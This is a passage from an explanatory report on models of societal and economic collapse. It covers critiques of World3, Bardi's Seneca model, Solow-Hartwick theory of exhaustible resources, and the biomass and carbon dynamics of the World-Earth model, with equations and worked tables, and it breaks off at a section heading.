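The extraction table shows why data from before the peak can't confirm the collapse. The share of capital needed for extraction stays at 5% until 40% of the resource is gone, so up to that point World3 would produce exactly the same curves if extraction never became harder. If resource use had grown by 4% a year from 1970, the world would have reached that point around 2009. Turner's data for 1970–2000 could not have distinguished a world heading for this collapse from one in which extraction never became harder.

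Before Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model, the standard run had an overall error of 0.332 and the doubled-resources run 0.347. These errors are very close, even though the two scenarios assume different amounts of the resource and collapse for different reasons. The data can count against scenarios that had already diverged, such as an early move to a stable population and constant capital, but we can't yet use them to determine which limit the world would reach first.

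People would also probably behave differently after the peak. World3 bases its social relationships, such as family size and spending habits, on a period of growth. *The Limits to Growth* acknowledges that a decline would greatly change these habits and that World3 does not try to model how. It says that any validity the model has lasts only until growth ends and collapse begins. Nebel and colleagues make the same reservation about their own version. World3 gives a reason to expect growth to end, but the steepness of its later curves is much less reliable.

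### The critics and the replies

William Nordhaus, who later built the DICE climate model, published an early attack on World2 in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973). World2 was a smaller model by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester, and the team had based World3 on it. Nordhaus objected that Forrester had not estimated the model's relationships from data, and that it lacked both continuing technical progress and prices that would steer people towards substitutes. Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had compared single links in the model with statistics that reflect many influences at once.

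World3 had a somewhat better basis in data. Its resource-use curve, for example, follows the pattern of steel consumption in different countries. Meadows and colleagues defended the weaker links by arguing that policymakers already rely on incomplete mental models, and that written equations at least let others see and criticise the assumptions. This is a good reason to build such a model, but it doesn't make the guesses in it more accurate.

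The objection about prices is harder to answer. Extraction in World3 costs more as the resource runs down, but the higher cost doesn't lead people to use less. Consumption per person depends only on wealth, unless the modellers add recycling or other savings by hand. In a real economy, a higher price encourages people to save materials, look for new deposits and develop alternatives. The economist Julian Simon argued that for this reason copper would never run out. He may have been too confident, since high prices cannot guarantee that a good substitute exists. Economists have a formal theory of when substitution is enough, and World3 is in effect built on the assumption that it never is.

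Researchers at the University of Sussex published a book-length critique, *Models of Doom* (1973). They found that World3's results depended heavily on a few key assumptions, which they considered too pessimistic. Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker of the research institute Resources for the Future told the US Congress the same year that population, capital and pollution can grow exponentially in World3, while technology improves only in separate steps.

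This difference has a large effect on how long a stock lasts. The stock in the earlier example, which lasts 60 years when use grows by 4% a year, would last 93 years if a new technology permanently cut the material needed per unit of output to a quarter. If the material needed per unit instead fell by 4.4% every year, total use would shrink by 0.4% a year and the stock would never run out, although the remainder would still become harder to extract. But improvement would have to continue at that rate for as long as the economy grew. After a century, industry would have to make the same goods with only about 1% as much material.

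The MIT team replied in *A Response to Sussex* that the critics had applied "micro reasoning to macro problems". They also complained that the critics had neither proposed another model nor specified which technical and social changes would allow growth to continue. *The Limits to Growth* had already given an example of rising costs, in which removing all the organic waste from a sugar factory's water would cost 100 times as much as removing 30%. The example shows why assuming endless improvement at no cost is as questionable as assuming a single step of improvement, though one factory can't show that progress in general must slow down.

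Other critics, including Vermeulen and de Jongh in 1976 and Castro in 2012, have focused on the model's sensitivity to small changes. The capital equation shows how this sensitivity arises. If capital lasts 10% longer, each unit of output needs 10% less capital and people consume 10% less of what industry makes, capital grows by 8.0% a year instead of 4.6% while resources are plentiful. Changing all three numbers by 10% in the other direction reduces growth to 1.5%. Over several decades, these different growth rates greatly affect how much of the resource is left. Historical data can rule out such changes before 1970, but they are much weaker evidence about changes that people might make later.

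Meadows and colleagues held that the structure of the feedback loops matters more than the exact numbers, which affect when a collapse happens but usually not whether it does. Every variation that Nebel and colleagues tried ended in overshoot and collapse, which gives this view some support. However, the adjusted parameters they list do not include the extraction table, and all their versions had to match the same past growth. Their result provides little evidence about what would happen if people reduced consumption or found substitutes.

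In *Groping in the Dark* (1982), Donella Meadows listed the assumptions in World3 that she considered most questionable and that also had a large effect on the results. One was that a unit of capital always produces the same output, however much capital there already is. Another was that investment gets only what is left after other spending. In the standard run, this rule turns a rising cost of extraction into a collapse. A society that protected investment by consuming less could keep its industry going for longer, though with a lower standard of living.

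### A decline faster than the growth

Much simpler models can also produce a rapid fall. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, begin with only two stocks, a non-renewable resource R and an economy E:

- change in R = −a × R × E
- change in E = a × R × E − b × E

The economy grows by turning the resource into capital, and a fixed share of capital wears out. The constant a sets the speed of extraction and b the speed of wear. Epidemic researchers use the same equations for a disease, with people who can still catch it in place of the resource and infected people in place of capital. The economy shrinks when too little of the resource is left to replace worn-out capital, just as an epidemic fades when too few people are left to infect.

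Bardi and colleagues describe the resulting production curve as a symmetric bell, like the Hubbert curve that geologists use for the rise and fall of oil production. The symmetry is only approximate, and holds best when growth is slow. The economy first grows at the rate a × R − b, and its later decline can never be faster than this. With a = 0.5, b = 0.1 and a starting resource of 1, it grows at a rate of 0.4 per time step at first and later shrinks at less than 0.1. (The paper gives these two constants the other way round, which would make the economy shrink from the start.)

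The curve can change shape when other stocks drain the economy. Bardi and colleagues add pollution and a "bureaucracy", meaning officials, armies, nobles, priests and others who don't produce goods. Resources feed the economy, the economy feeds the bureaucracy, and every stage adds to pollution. Each flow depends on the sizes of the stocks it connects, so as a stock grows, it takes more from the one that supports it. A stock in the middle of this chain can lose its supply when the drain on it is greatest, which they compare to a candle burning at both ends.

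In most runs of this larger model, stocks fall faster than they rose. Bardi calls this the Seneca shape, after the Roman philosopher who remarked that growth is slow but ruin is rapid. It fits this report's definition of collapse. The result depends on the model's constants, and different stocks can fall at different times. In some runs the bureaucracy disappears before the economy, which Bardi and colleagues compare to the way small feudal states replaced the Western Roman Empire. In others it outlasts the economy, as Constantinople outlasted most of its empire. These are only analogies, because they did not fit the model to data from either empire.

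World3 has similar drains, because extraction and farming compete with investment for the output of a shrinking industry. The rapid fall also appears in a model with four stocks, so it is less likely to be a product of World3's many details. But both models assume that nothing replaces the resource, so the economy must eventually disappear. In Bardi's two-stock version, where depletion is the only problem, the economy declines no faster than it grew.

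## Economic models of an exhaustible resource

Unlike World3 and Bardi's smaller models, the standard economic models of an exhaustible resource let capital replace the resource. In 1974, partly in response to *The Limits to Growth*, the *Review of Economic Studies* published a special issue in which Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz worked out when an economy could outlast its exhaustible resources. In *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, Stiglitz (1974) named three forces that can offset depletion: technical change, the replacement of resources by capital, and returns to scale.

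### One finite stock and three cases

Groth (2015), in *Natural resources and economic growth*, sets out the model that these papers share. Each year people produce an output Y from capital K, labour L and a flow of fuel R:

Y = F(K, L, R)

(K now stands for capital, not the capacity of the land.) People consume part of the output and invest the rest, which adds to K. All the fuel they ever use comes from a finite stock, so R must eventually shrink towards zero. Extraction is assumed to cost nothing, so the model leaves out the rising extraction costs that bring down industry in World3.

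Whether output must shrink along with R depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and fuel. Suppose that fuel becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. The elasticity, σ, is the percentage by which firms that minimise their costs then raise their ratio of capital to fuel. Substitution here includes insulating a house to save heating oil, replacing a coal plant with solar panels, recycling, and switching to goods that contain less material. If σ is the same at every level of fuel use, and between every pair of inputs, the production function is:

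Y = (a × K^ψ + b × L^ψ + c × R^ψ)^(1/ψ), where σ = 1 / (1 − ψ) and a + b + c = 1

Suppose the elasticity σ is above one, say 2, so that ψ is 0.5, and let c be 0.05. If capital, labour and fuel all start at 1, output is also 1. If the fuel runs out while capital and labour stay at 1, output falls by about a tenth, to 0.95² or roughly 0.90, so depletion can't end the economy.

**Elasticity below one.** If σ is 0.5, then ψ is −1 and the function becomes Y = 1 / (a/K + b/L + c/R). Output can never exceed R/c, however much capital people build. With c at 0.05, a unit of fuel yields at most 20 units of output, so a stock of 1,000 units yields at most 20,000 in total. Consumption must therefore eventually fall towards zero. Returns to scale help, but Groth notes that they can't prevent this on their own.

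**Elasticity of exactly one.** The function takes the Cobb-Douglas form, here with sample values for the exponents:

Y = K^0.30 × L^0.65 × R^0.05

In a competitive market, each exponent equals the share of income that goes to the owners of that input. Production requires fuel, but output per unit of fuel has no upper limit. The economists of the 1970s studied this borderline case most closely.

### How a small stock could last forever

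In the working paper *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources*, Solow (1973) examined whether every generation could consume the same amount. Solow found that they could, given a constant population, capital that never wears out and no technical progress, if capital's share of income is larger than the resource's share. In practice, capital's share is several times larger.

With constant labour, output stays constant if K^0.30 × R^0.05 does, so fuel use (R) must be proportional to capital (K) raised to the power −0.30/0.05, or K^−6. Doubling capital therefore cuts the fuel needed to 1/64. Suppose output is 100 units a year, of which people consume 95 and invest 5, and capital starts at 300. Capital after t years is then 300 + 5t, and fuel use is (1 + t/60)^−6 times its starting rate. Total fuel use over all future time equals only 12 years' use at the starting rate.

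| Year | Capital | Yearly fuel use, % of starting rate | Fuel left, % of stock | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| 30 | 450 | 8.8 | 13 | 6.7% |
| 60 | 600 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 5% |
| 120 | 900 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 3.3% |
| 240 | 1,500 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 2% |

If the two shares were equal, fuel use would fall only in proportion to 1/K. The yearly amounts would then add up to more than any finite stock.

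The 5 units of investment equal the resource rent, the 5% of output that goes to the owners of the fuel. Solow noticed that investing exactly this amount, which replaces the fuel used with machines of equal value, gives the highest consumption that can last. John Hartwick generalised the result, now known as Hartwick's rule, in *Intergenerational equity and the investing of rents from exhaustible resources* (1977). In the first year of the example, fuel use falls at a rate of 10% a year, which on its own would cut output by 0.5%, but capital grows by 1.7%, which offsets the loss.

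Rising prices are supposed to bring this about. Under Hotelling's rule, an owner leaves fuel in the ground only if they expect its price to rise as fast as the return on other investments. The fuel price in the example therefore starts by rising 10% a year. Nordhaus found this price signal missing from World3's predecessor. Actual fuel prices have risen much more slowly. In *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) find no trend in oil prices over the very long run and an average rise of 1.3% a year in US fossil-fuel prices from 1949 to 2018.

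Even where constant consumption is possible, people may not choose it. Hartwick's rule is meant for a society that has already decided to treat its descendants as equals. As capital accumulates, its return falls, reaching 2% after 240 years in the example. People who value consumption now more than later will at some point find the return too low to justify saving. In Dasgupta and Heal's version of the model, a planner with this preference eventually lets consumption decline towards zero.

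### Worn-out capital and growing populations

Solow's result depends on capital growing without limit, but real capital wears out. If capital loses 5% of its value a year, replacing what is lost takes 15 of the 100 units of output at first and would take all 100 once capital reached 2,000. Capital can't grow beyond that point, so fuel use can't fall to zero without output falling too. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) warn that a constant rate of decay is a powerful threat to lasting consumption.

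The theorem fails, but in the example the failure takes a very long time. If people consumed only 50 units a year, capital would rise towards 1,000 and fuel use would level off at about 1/1,400 of its starting rate, so the same 12-year stock would last more than 13,000 years. This result depends entirely on the Cobb-Douglas function still holding when machines do almost all the work that fuel once did. Groth cautions that the elasticity might be very different in an economy with so much capital per unit of fuel.

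A population that grows by a fixed percentage also rules out constant consumption per person unless technology improves. (Cheviakov and Hartwick note that some other patterns of population growth are compatible with it.) For steady growth, Groth derives a formula that becomes, with the sample shares:

growth of income per person = (technical progress − 0.05 × (population growth + depletion rate)) / 0.70

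The depletion rate is the share of the remaining stock that people use each year. With population growth and depletion both at 1% a year, income per person grows if technical progress exceeds 0.1% a year. Without technical progress, income per person falls by 0.14% a year and takes about 485 years to halve. In the Cobb-Douglas case, running down the fuel therefore leads at worst to a very slow decline, because fuel has a small share in production.

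An elasticity below one requires much more technical progress, enough to raise what people get from each unit of fuel at least as fast as fuel use falls. People have managed this for long periods. Groth cites Dasgupta's figure that a kilowatt-hour of electricity took nearly seven pounds of coal in 1900 and less than one pound by the 1960s, an improvement of about 3% a year. But a pound of good coal contains only about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so even a perfect power station would need more than a quarter of a pound for each kilowatt-hour.

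### The physical minimum

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen thought that the Cobb-Douglas function was physically impossible at its extremes, and his former student Herman Daly argued the same for decades. Machines and workers turn energy and materials into goods. They can't replace those inputs, and building and repairing machines uses up more of both. In Daly's comparison, a baker can't make a larger cake from the same flour and eggs by stirring harder or buying a bigger oven. Energy also becomes less useful as people use it, by the second law of thermodynamics, so they can't recycle it as they can copper.

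Suppose that making 100 units of output always takes at least 1% of the original fuel use. The economy in the table reaches this physical minimum after 69 years and uses up the rest of its fuel 26 years later, so a stock that was supposed to last forever is gone in 95 years. If the stock had equalled 100 years of use at the starting rate instead of 12, it would have lasted almost 9,000 years. The objection is therefore right that the fuel cannot last forever, but how soon the minimum matters depends on its level and on the size of the stock.

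Solow and Stiglitz replied to Daly in 1997. Stiglitz explained that the models were meant for the next 50 or 60 years, even though their equations run to infinity. Groth adds that growth means growth in value. A newer microprocessor is worth more than an old one without containing more material, and richer people spend a larger share of their income on services. Some energy is still necessary, and Groth accepts that an economy can last in the very long run only if non-renewable resources become inessential.

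After that concession, the question is whether other sources of energy, rather than capital, can replace fossil fuel. Dasgupta and Heal had already considered a "backstop technology", a lasting energy source that becomes available at some unknown date and makes the old fuel unnecessary. Sunlight, which reaches the Earth continuously, is the obvious candidate now that renewable energy has become cheap. If Georgescu-Roegen is right, the elasticity of substitution between capital and energy in general must fall below one at some point as energy use approaches zero. But a civilisation that runs out of fossil fuel only needs to replace it with other energy, and the elasticity between those two can be much higher.

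### How easily energy is replaced in practice

Studies from the 1970s disagreed about whether capital and energy are substitutes or complements, and a later review by Eric Neumayer, which Groth cites, found the evidence inconclusive. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2012), in *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, estimated the elasticity of substitution from yearly US data beginning in 1949. If the elasticity were one, fossil fuel's share of national income would be constant, because people would cut their use in proportion to any rise in price. Instead, the share followed the price closely. It was about 3% in 1949, jumped with oil prices in the 1970s, and fell sharply between 1981 and the late 1990s.

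For each possible elasticity of substitution, the data imply a history of how efficiently the economy used fuel. Hassler and colleagues assumed that technology changes fairly smoothly and looked for the elasticity that gave the smoothest history. The best estimate was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.013, so there is practically no substitution within a year.

A sudden fuel shortage reduces output much more when the elasticity of substitution between fuel and other inputs is very low. Suppose fuel use falls by 20% and everything else stays the same. With a fuel share of 5%, output falls by about 1% if the elasticity is one, and by about 15% if it is 0.02, the value Hassler and colleagues used in their later world model.

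People take time to adapt, partly because they first have to modify or replace equipment. *Nonrenewable Resource Allocation under Intertemporally Dependent Demand* mentions a common view that energy users were still responding several years after the price rises of 1973 and 1979. Research also changes direction. Hassler and colleagues estimate that energy-saving technology hardly improved between 1949 and 1973 and then advanced quickly, while progress in the use of capital and labour tended to slow. Part of the measured saving may come from importing energy-intensive goods, since US figures exclude the fuel burned abroad to make them.

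In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), the same three economists conclude that consumption can keep growing in the long run even if energy prices rise forever, and that energy would take only a modest share of income. Their 2012 paper was less optimistic, putting energy's long-run share at close to half of all income if oil were the only source, about ten times the post-war level, and just under 30% if there were an alternative such as coal or renewables. In that paper, they called it "a leap of faith" to assume that research would be as successful in future as it had been in the past.

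*Finite Resources and the World Economy* models a world with near-zero substitution in the short run and research that can save fuel. Oil use rises for 46 years while capital is still scarce, then declines towards zero without ending growth. In a second version, Hassler and colleagues add renewable energy and assume an elasticity of substitution above one between it and oil, so neither is essential. The economy therefore survives the loss of oil by assumption, and the simulation is useful mainly for tracing the path it takes.

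The evidence suggests that an economy's ability to substitute for fuel depends on how quickly the supply declines. World3 allows no substitution, and a Cobb-Douglas function assumes it works equally well at every speed, so neither fits the evidence. If fuel declines over many decades, people have time to replace equipment and develop alternatives. The same loss within a few years could make output collapse. All the long-run estimates come from a period when total energy was plentiful, so they are a poor guide to an economy that has to do its research and rebuild its equipment while energy is running short.

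### When the number of people responds

In the 1974 model, population follows a fixed path regardless of income. *Sustainable Growth and Secular Trends* (Peretto and Valente, 2024) lets families choose how many children to have in an economy that needs an exhaustible resource. It extends the model in *Through scarcity to prosperity* (Peretto, 2021), where growth first comes from using up nature, then passes through a phase of early innovation, and is finally driven by knowledge alone.

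Population growth has two opposite effects. More people means less of the resource for each of them, which lowers output per worker. But a firm pays for research only if it can sell enough to cover the cost, and more people make a larger market. The economy can end up in one of three ways:

- With enough of the resource at the start, the market grows, firms begin to innovate, and knowledge eventually raises income faster than depletion lowers it. Population must change only slowly for this to last.
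- With too little of the resource, depletion shrinks the market before innovation begins. Output per worker then falls without end, although the population may keep growing.
- Firms may also develop new products but never reach the scale at which improving them pays. Population grows and living standards fall.

The third path can't last if people need a minimum amount to live on. Births eventually fall below deaths, and the population shrinks towards zero. Peretto and Valente call all such endings collapse, but their own sample values imply a slow decline. Without innovation, and once extraction has stopped getting cheaper, output per worker falls by about 0.5% a year and halves in about 137 years. (Their date for the peak of resource extraction, about 139 years from the start with a discount rate of 2%, seems to be a slip. Their formula gives 35 years, because 1/0.02 is 50 and not 200.)

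Failure is possible partly because the production function makes the resource essential in every phase, with no renewable energy for a poor society to turn to. The finding that small markets can prevent innovation still matters for any society that must replace its fuel after its population or trade has shrunk.

An earlier paper, *Growth on a finite planet* (Peretto and Valente, 2015), models a fixed resource such as land instead of an exhaustible one. The model has a steady state in which the scarcity of land keeps the population constant while income grows exponentially. This state is an attractor if labour and land are substitutes (elasticity above one). If the population grows too large, incomes change in a way that lowers births, and the population returns to its earlier level.

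If labour and land are complements, with an elasticity below one, the same steady state is unstable. Changes in income and births then reinforce each other, and the population either explodes or collapses. *Growth on a Finite Planet*, a 2011 version of the paper, calls this collapse "human extinction". It also finds that a minimum resource requirement creates another steady state, with a constant population, even when labour and land are complements. A physical minimum prevents Solow's economy from lasting forever, but in this model it can stop runaway population growth, because land provides services every year and never runs out. The model assumes a fixed quantity of land, so a growing population reduces the land available per person without degrading it.

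## The World-Earth model: a society that lives on biomass

In the World-Earth model, unlike Peretto and Valente's, people can degrade the land they live on. Nitzbon, Heitzig and Parlitz (2017), in *Sustainability, collapse and oscillations in a simple World-Earth model*, first ran the model for a world without fossil fuel, where biomass is the only source of energy. The outcome is an empty desert, a steady population or an endless cycle, depending on how productive people are and how much they depend directly on nature.

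### Five stocks and their equations

The stocks are land carbon L (plants and soils), carbon in the air A, carbon in fossil deposits G, population P and capital K. L no longer stands for people or labour. Time runs in years:

- change in L = (l0 − lT × T) × √T × L − (a0 + aT × T) × L − B
- change in A = −(change in L) + F + d × (M − m × A)
- change in G = −F
- change in P = P × (2 × p × W × WP / (W² + WP²) − q / W)
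- change in K = i × Y − k × K

Photosynthesis adds carbon to the land, while respiration (the carbon that living plants and decaying matter release) and the harvest B remove it. The model expresses temperature, T, as air carbon per square kilometre of land, A/Σ. More carbon in the air helps plants grow, but warmth slows photosynthesis and speeds up respiration.

Carbon that leaves the land enters the air, as does carbon from burned fossil fuel, F. The paper's main text leaves F out of the second equation, but its appendix includes it. The last term in that equation is the exchange with the upper ocean, which holds M, the rest of a fixed total. The two terms in the population equation are the birth and death rates at well-being W. In the last equation, i is the share of output Y that people invest, and k is the rate at which capital wears out.

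The economy follows from four more formulas:

- B = aB × L² × (P × K)^0.4 / (eB × (aB × L² + aF × G²)^0.8)
- F = aF × G² × (P × K)^0.4 / (eF × (aB × L² + aF × G²)^0.8)
- Y = yE × (eB × B + eF × F)
- W = (1 − i) × Y / P + wL × L / Σ

Energy use rises with population and capital, and it shifts towards whichever source is more plentiful and easier to exploit. Biomass and fuel are perfect substitutes, but output is proportional to energy, so capital can't replace energy at all. The last term in the formula for W represents the direct services of nature, such as clean water.

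Nitzbon (2016), in *Bifurcation Analysis and Parameter Estimation in Low-Dimensional Models of Global Human-Nature Coevolution*, a master's thesis, explains where the constants come from.

| Constants | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Σ, land area | 150 million km² | geography |
| total carbon | 4,000 GtC in land, air and upper ocean; 1,500 GtC in fossil deposits | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
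| l0, lT, a0, aT | 26.4; 1.1 million; 0.0298; 3,200 | IPCC carbon flows before industrialisation and today |
| d, m | 0.01; 1.5 | the same IPCC figures |
| p, WP, q | 0.04; $2,000; 20 | birth and death rates by country and income |
| i, k | 0.25; 0.1 | World Bank investment data; earlier studies of wear |
| eB and eF; yE | 40 GJ per tonne of carbon; $147 per GJ | fuel properties; world energy use and output |
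| b, harvest rate without fossil fuel | 0.00000054 | estimates of the world harvest, 1910–2005 |
| yB, output per tonne of harvested carbon | $247 | value of world farm output, 1990–2005 |
| aB, aF, wL | no estimate | varied from run to run |

No statistics measure anything close to the last three. The figure for yB has a statistical error of only 3%, but Nitzbon had little confidence in it, because it describes modern farming, while the runs without fossil fuel represent pre-industrial societies.

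### Forest, desert and the threshold between them

Without people, carbon moves only between the land, the air and the upper ocean. The ocean and air exchange carbon until the ocean holds 1.5 times as much as the air, so if the land holds L of the total 4,000 GtC, the air ends up with (4,000 − L) / 2.5. The table shows the yearly flows for four sizes of the land stock, all in GtC.

| Land carbon | Air carbon | Photosynthesis | Respiration | Change in land carbon |
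|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 320 | 112.4 | 117.2 | −4.8 |
| 2,500 | 600 | 110.0 | 106.5 | +3.5 |
| 2,000 | 800 | 94.8 | 93.7 | +1.1 |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 73.8 | 76.7 | −2.9 |

When the land holds 3,200 GtC, the air has so little carbon that plants can't grow fast enough to replace what decays. When the land holds only 1,500 GtC, the extra carbon in the air has warmed the planet. Each tonne of land carbon then gains about 12% more from photosynthesis than it does at 2,500 GtC, but loses about 20% more through respiration. The land therefore has two stable states, forest and desert. Nitzbon and colleagues put the forest state at 72% of the total 4,000 GtC, or 2,880 GtC. In the desert state, the land holds no carbon and the air holds 1,600 GtC, almost three times the pre-industrial amount. The threshold between the two states is at 54%, or 2,160 GtC.

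The printed constants give 75% and 46% instead. Rounding could explain the discrepancy, because the change in land carbon is a small difference between two large flows. A 1% error in photosynthesis shifts that change by about 1 GtC a year.

Before industrialisation, the land held about 2,500 GtC and the air 600, compared with 2,480 and 840 today. Nitzbon and colleagues found that today's stocks already lie on the desert side, so the land might lose its carbon even without further human influence. They also acknowledged that this part of the model doesn't reproduce the recent past well. Starting from the pre-industrial stocks, land carbon rises and air carbon falls in the model, whereas the real stocks moved the other way because people cleared land and burned fuel.

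There are two other reasons not to rely on the finding. A year earlier, Nitzbon concluded from the same default constants only that continued human interference might push the carbon cycle into the range of the desert state. And with the constants as printed, today's stocks return to the forest state.

Nitzbon also varied lT, which sets how strongly warmth slows photosynthesis, within its error range of 1.1 ± 0.6 million. The desert is no longer stable at the low end, and the forest state disappears at the high end. The forest is the only stable state in a similar carbon model by Anderies and colleagues. Nitzbon stressed that the World-Earth model can collapse only because its desert is stable. Whether it can collapse therefore depends on a constant that is uncertain by more than half its value.

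### The break-even level of well-being

Births equal deaths when 2 × p × W × WP / (W² + WP²) = q / W. Solving for W gives the break-even level:

W* = WP × √(q / (2 × p × WP − q)) = 2,000 × √(20/140) ≈ $756 a person a year

The unrounded results of Nitzbon's fit would give about $672. The formula contains only the three demographic constants, so better tools or a richer forest would not change this value.

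| Well-being, $ a year | Births | Deaths | Population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.5% | 5.0% | −3.5% |
| 756 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 4.0% | 1.0% | +3.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.2% | +1.3% |
| 40,000 | 0.40% | 0.05% | +0.35% |

The modelled population always grows when W is above $756, because births per death equal 8 × W² / (W² + 2,000²), which rises towards eight as people get richer. In rich countries today, by contrast, women have on average fewer than the roughly 2.1 children needed to replace their parents' generation, and in Japan and Italy deaths exceed births.

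The error is mostly in the death rate. In Nitzbon's data, the death rate falls to about 1% a year at an income of $10,000 and then hardly changes, because everyone dies eventually. But the modelled rate keeps falling, and at $40,000 it is so low that people in a steady population would live for 2,000 years on average. Nitzbon tried more flexible curves, which fitted the data better, but kept the simple ones to limit the number of constants.

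As a result, people in the model can't stay well off. Whenever well-being is above $756, the population grows until well-being falls back to that level. Nitzbon calls this the "Malthusian trap" and notes that real output per person had reached about $7,600 by 2008. The assumption suits farming societies better, since output per person changed little for centuries before industrialisation. Estimates for that period range from $470 to $620 in 1990 dollars.

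### Two farming societies

For a society without fossil fuel, Nitzbon and colleagues assumed that each person has a fixed amount of capital. The economy then reduces to two formulas:

- B = b × L^0.4 × P^0.6
- W = yB × B / P + wL × L / Σ

Nothing is set aside for investment here. The published population figures come out only if people consume everything they produce.

In the World-Earth model, the harvest doubles if both the forest and the population double. In Brander and Taylor's Easter Island model it would quadruple, which Nitzbon considered unrealistic. People in the new model also keep up more of their harvest as the forest shrinks. If half the forest disappears and the population stays the same, the harvest falls by 24%, compared with 50% in the Easter Island model.

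The first two runs both start with 500,000 people on a forested planet and leave out the direct services of nature (wL = 0). At the default productivity of $247 per tonne, each person at first has about $17,000 a year. As the population grows, each person has less land and well-being falls. The population peaks near one billion after about 600 years and then declines, but the forest keeps shrinking. The loss speeds up after about 800 years, and by about year 1,200 the planet is an empty desert. (In Nitzbon's thesis, the last people die closer to year 1,500.) The population falls about as fast as it rose, while the land stock undergoes a biosphere collapse.

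With productivity halved, the population grows less and levels off at about 200 million people after about 400 years. The land still holds about 2,700 GtC, and the society can continue indefinitely.

Nitzbon and colleagues compared the 200 million with estimates of world population in the Middle Ages, which Nitzbon gives as 200–500 million. The agreement is weak evidence for the model, because with the default value it had predicted a global collapse that never happened. Nitzbon suggested three explanations for this: the carbon cycle is uncertain, earlier farmers were less productive, or fossil fuels eased the pressure on land just in time. The third doesn't fit the default run, in which collapse follows within about 1,200 years when the population is half a million. The actual world population passed half a million many thousands of years before people began to burn much coal.

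### Why higher productivity destroys the forest

In the model, a society that gets twice as much value from each tonne of biomass uses the gain to grow, though it could live just as well on half the harvest. The table compares it with the less efficient society at the break-even level.

| | Default productivity | Half of that |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a tonne of harvested carbon | $247 | $124 |
| Harvest needed per person per year | 3.1 tonnes | 6.1 tonnes |
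| People per GtC of land carbon | 414,000 | 73,000 |
| Yearly harvest as a share of land carbon | 0.127% | 0.045% |

Doubling productivity halves the biomass that each person needs, but the population becomes more than five times as large, so the total harvest nearly triples. Nitzbon calculated that the land could support a constant population of at most about 300 million, which implies that the land can replace roughly 0.06% of its carbon a year. The less productive society takes less than that, and the more productive one takes twice that amount. The harvest exceeds what the land can replace once productivity rises above about 60% of the default.

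The population shrinks only in proportion to the forest, so people keep harvesting about 0.13% of its remaining carbon and the forest doesn't recover. In Brander and Taylor's model, a thinner forest regrows faster relative to its size, so regrowth eventually catches up with the harvest. In the World-Earth model, regrowth peaks at about half the harvest rate, and then warming makes it negative.

Lower birth rates can prevent the collapse. When Nitzbon reduced the maximum birth rate from 4% to 1% a year, the default society could coexist with the forest. The break-even level rises from $756 to $2,000, so people are also richer. But the society must keep births low permanently and start before the forest is too thin. A higher death rate also protects the forest in the same equations.

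The collapse at default productivity depends on very small percentages. With the printed constants, the land can replace up to 0.14% of its carbon a year, and the default society settles at about 1.1 billion people with its forest intact. These constants also don't seem to match their source. They give 119 GtC a year for today's photosynthesis, but Nitzbon lists an IPCC figure of 123 GtC. Constants that match both the pre-industrial and the present figure would raise the maximum regrowth to about 0.19% a year, well above what the default society takes.

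A more basic problem is that the model treats the whole harvest as a loss on top of normal respiration. Most of an unharvested wheat crop would rot within a few years and release its carbon anyway. According to the model's formula, the 6.5 billion people alive in 2005 harvested about 9.5 GtC a year, roughly six times what the modelled land can replace. In the IPCC figures, photosynthesis now exceeds respiration by only about 4 GtC a year. If the harvest were a separate loss, the land would be losing more than 5 GtC a year, but it has lost only about 20 GtC in total since pre-industrial times. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much ordinary farming depletes the land. Permanently clearing a forest is different, because the carbon in its trees does not return.

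### Cycles in a society that depends on nature directly

In the third run, nature contributes to well-being directly. Nitzbon and colleagues set productivity to 1% of the default and wL to 44.25 million. The full forest is then worth about $850 a year to each person, while consumption at the population's peak adds only about $10.

Crowding has almost no immediate effect on these people, because each benefits from the whole forest however many others there are. The population keeps growing until the forest has thinned enough to push well-being below $756. By then there are too many people for the forest to recover, so it keeps shrinking even as the population falls. Once few enough people are left, the forest grows back and the population grows again. The first peak, of about 500 million people, comes after some 1,500 years, and the low point about 800 years later. The cycle then repeats about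 every 2,000 years, with almost eight times as many people at the peak as at the low point.

Ecologists see the same pattern in predators and their prey. Historians have described shorter cycles, lasting centuries, in single states and regions, but they attribute these to social conflict rather than the carbon cycle.

The run depends on the assumption that people don't have to divide nature's services among themselves. This is reasonable for a mild climate or a fine view, but not for wild food for hunter-gatherers, one of the examples that Nitzbon and colleagues give, because food that one person eats is not available to anyone else. If people had to divide most of nature's services, well-being would fall as soon as the population grew, as it does in the first two runs.

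### The map of five regimes

Nitzbon and colleagues also mapped the outcome for many combinations of yB and wL, with productivities up to about a sixth of the default and wL between 35 and 55 million. The first two runs, with wL at zero, lie outside this range. The map has five regimes but only three kinds of outcome, because some regimes differ only in states that the system never settles in.

- In two regimes, where both values are low, people and forest can coexist in a steady state.
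- In two others, where either value is high, every populated world ends as a desert.
- In a very small regime between them, the cycles persist.

The desert is an attractor in all five regimes, so even under favourable parameter values, a society that starts with too little forest or too many people can end there. The cycles require such a precise combination of values that they are unlikely to describe any real society. Near the cyclic regime, Nitzbon found oscillations that die away.

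A high wL is dangerous because, like high productivity, it keeps births above deaths for longer. If wL is above about 52 million, nature's services alone keep well-being above the break-even level until the forest has shrunk to the 2,160 GtC threshold. People in the model never decide to cut less, however highly they value the forest, because well-being affects only births and deaths.

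## The World-Earth model: what happens when fossil fuels run out

Farming societies in the World-Earth model can ruin their land without using fossil fuels. Nitzbon and colleagues next added a deposit of 1,500 GtC of fossil fuel and let people accumulate capital, a setup that roughly describes the world since industrialisation. They asked how the population's fate depends on its mix of fossil fuel and biomass.

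### Three mixes of fuel and biomass

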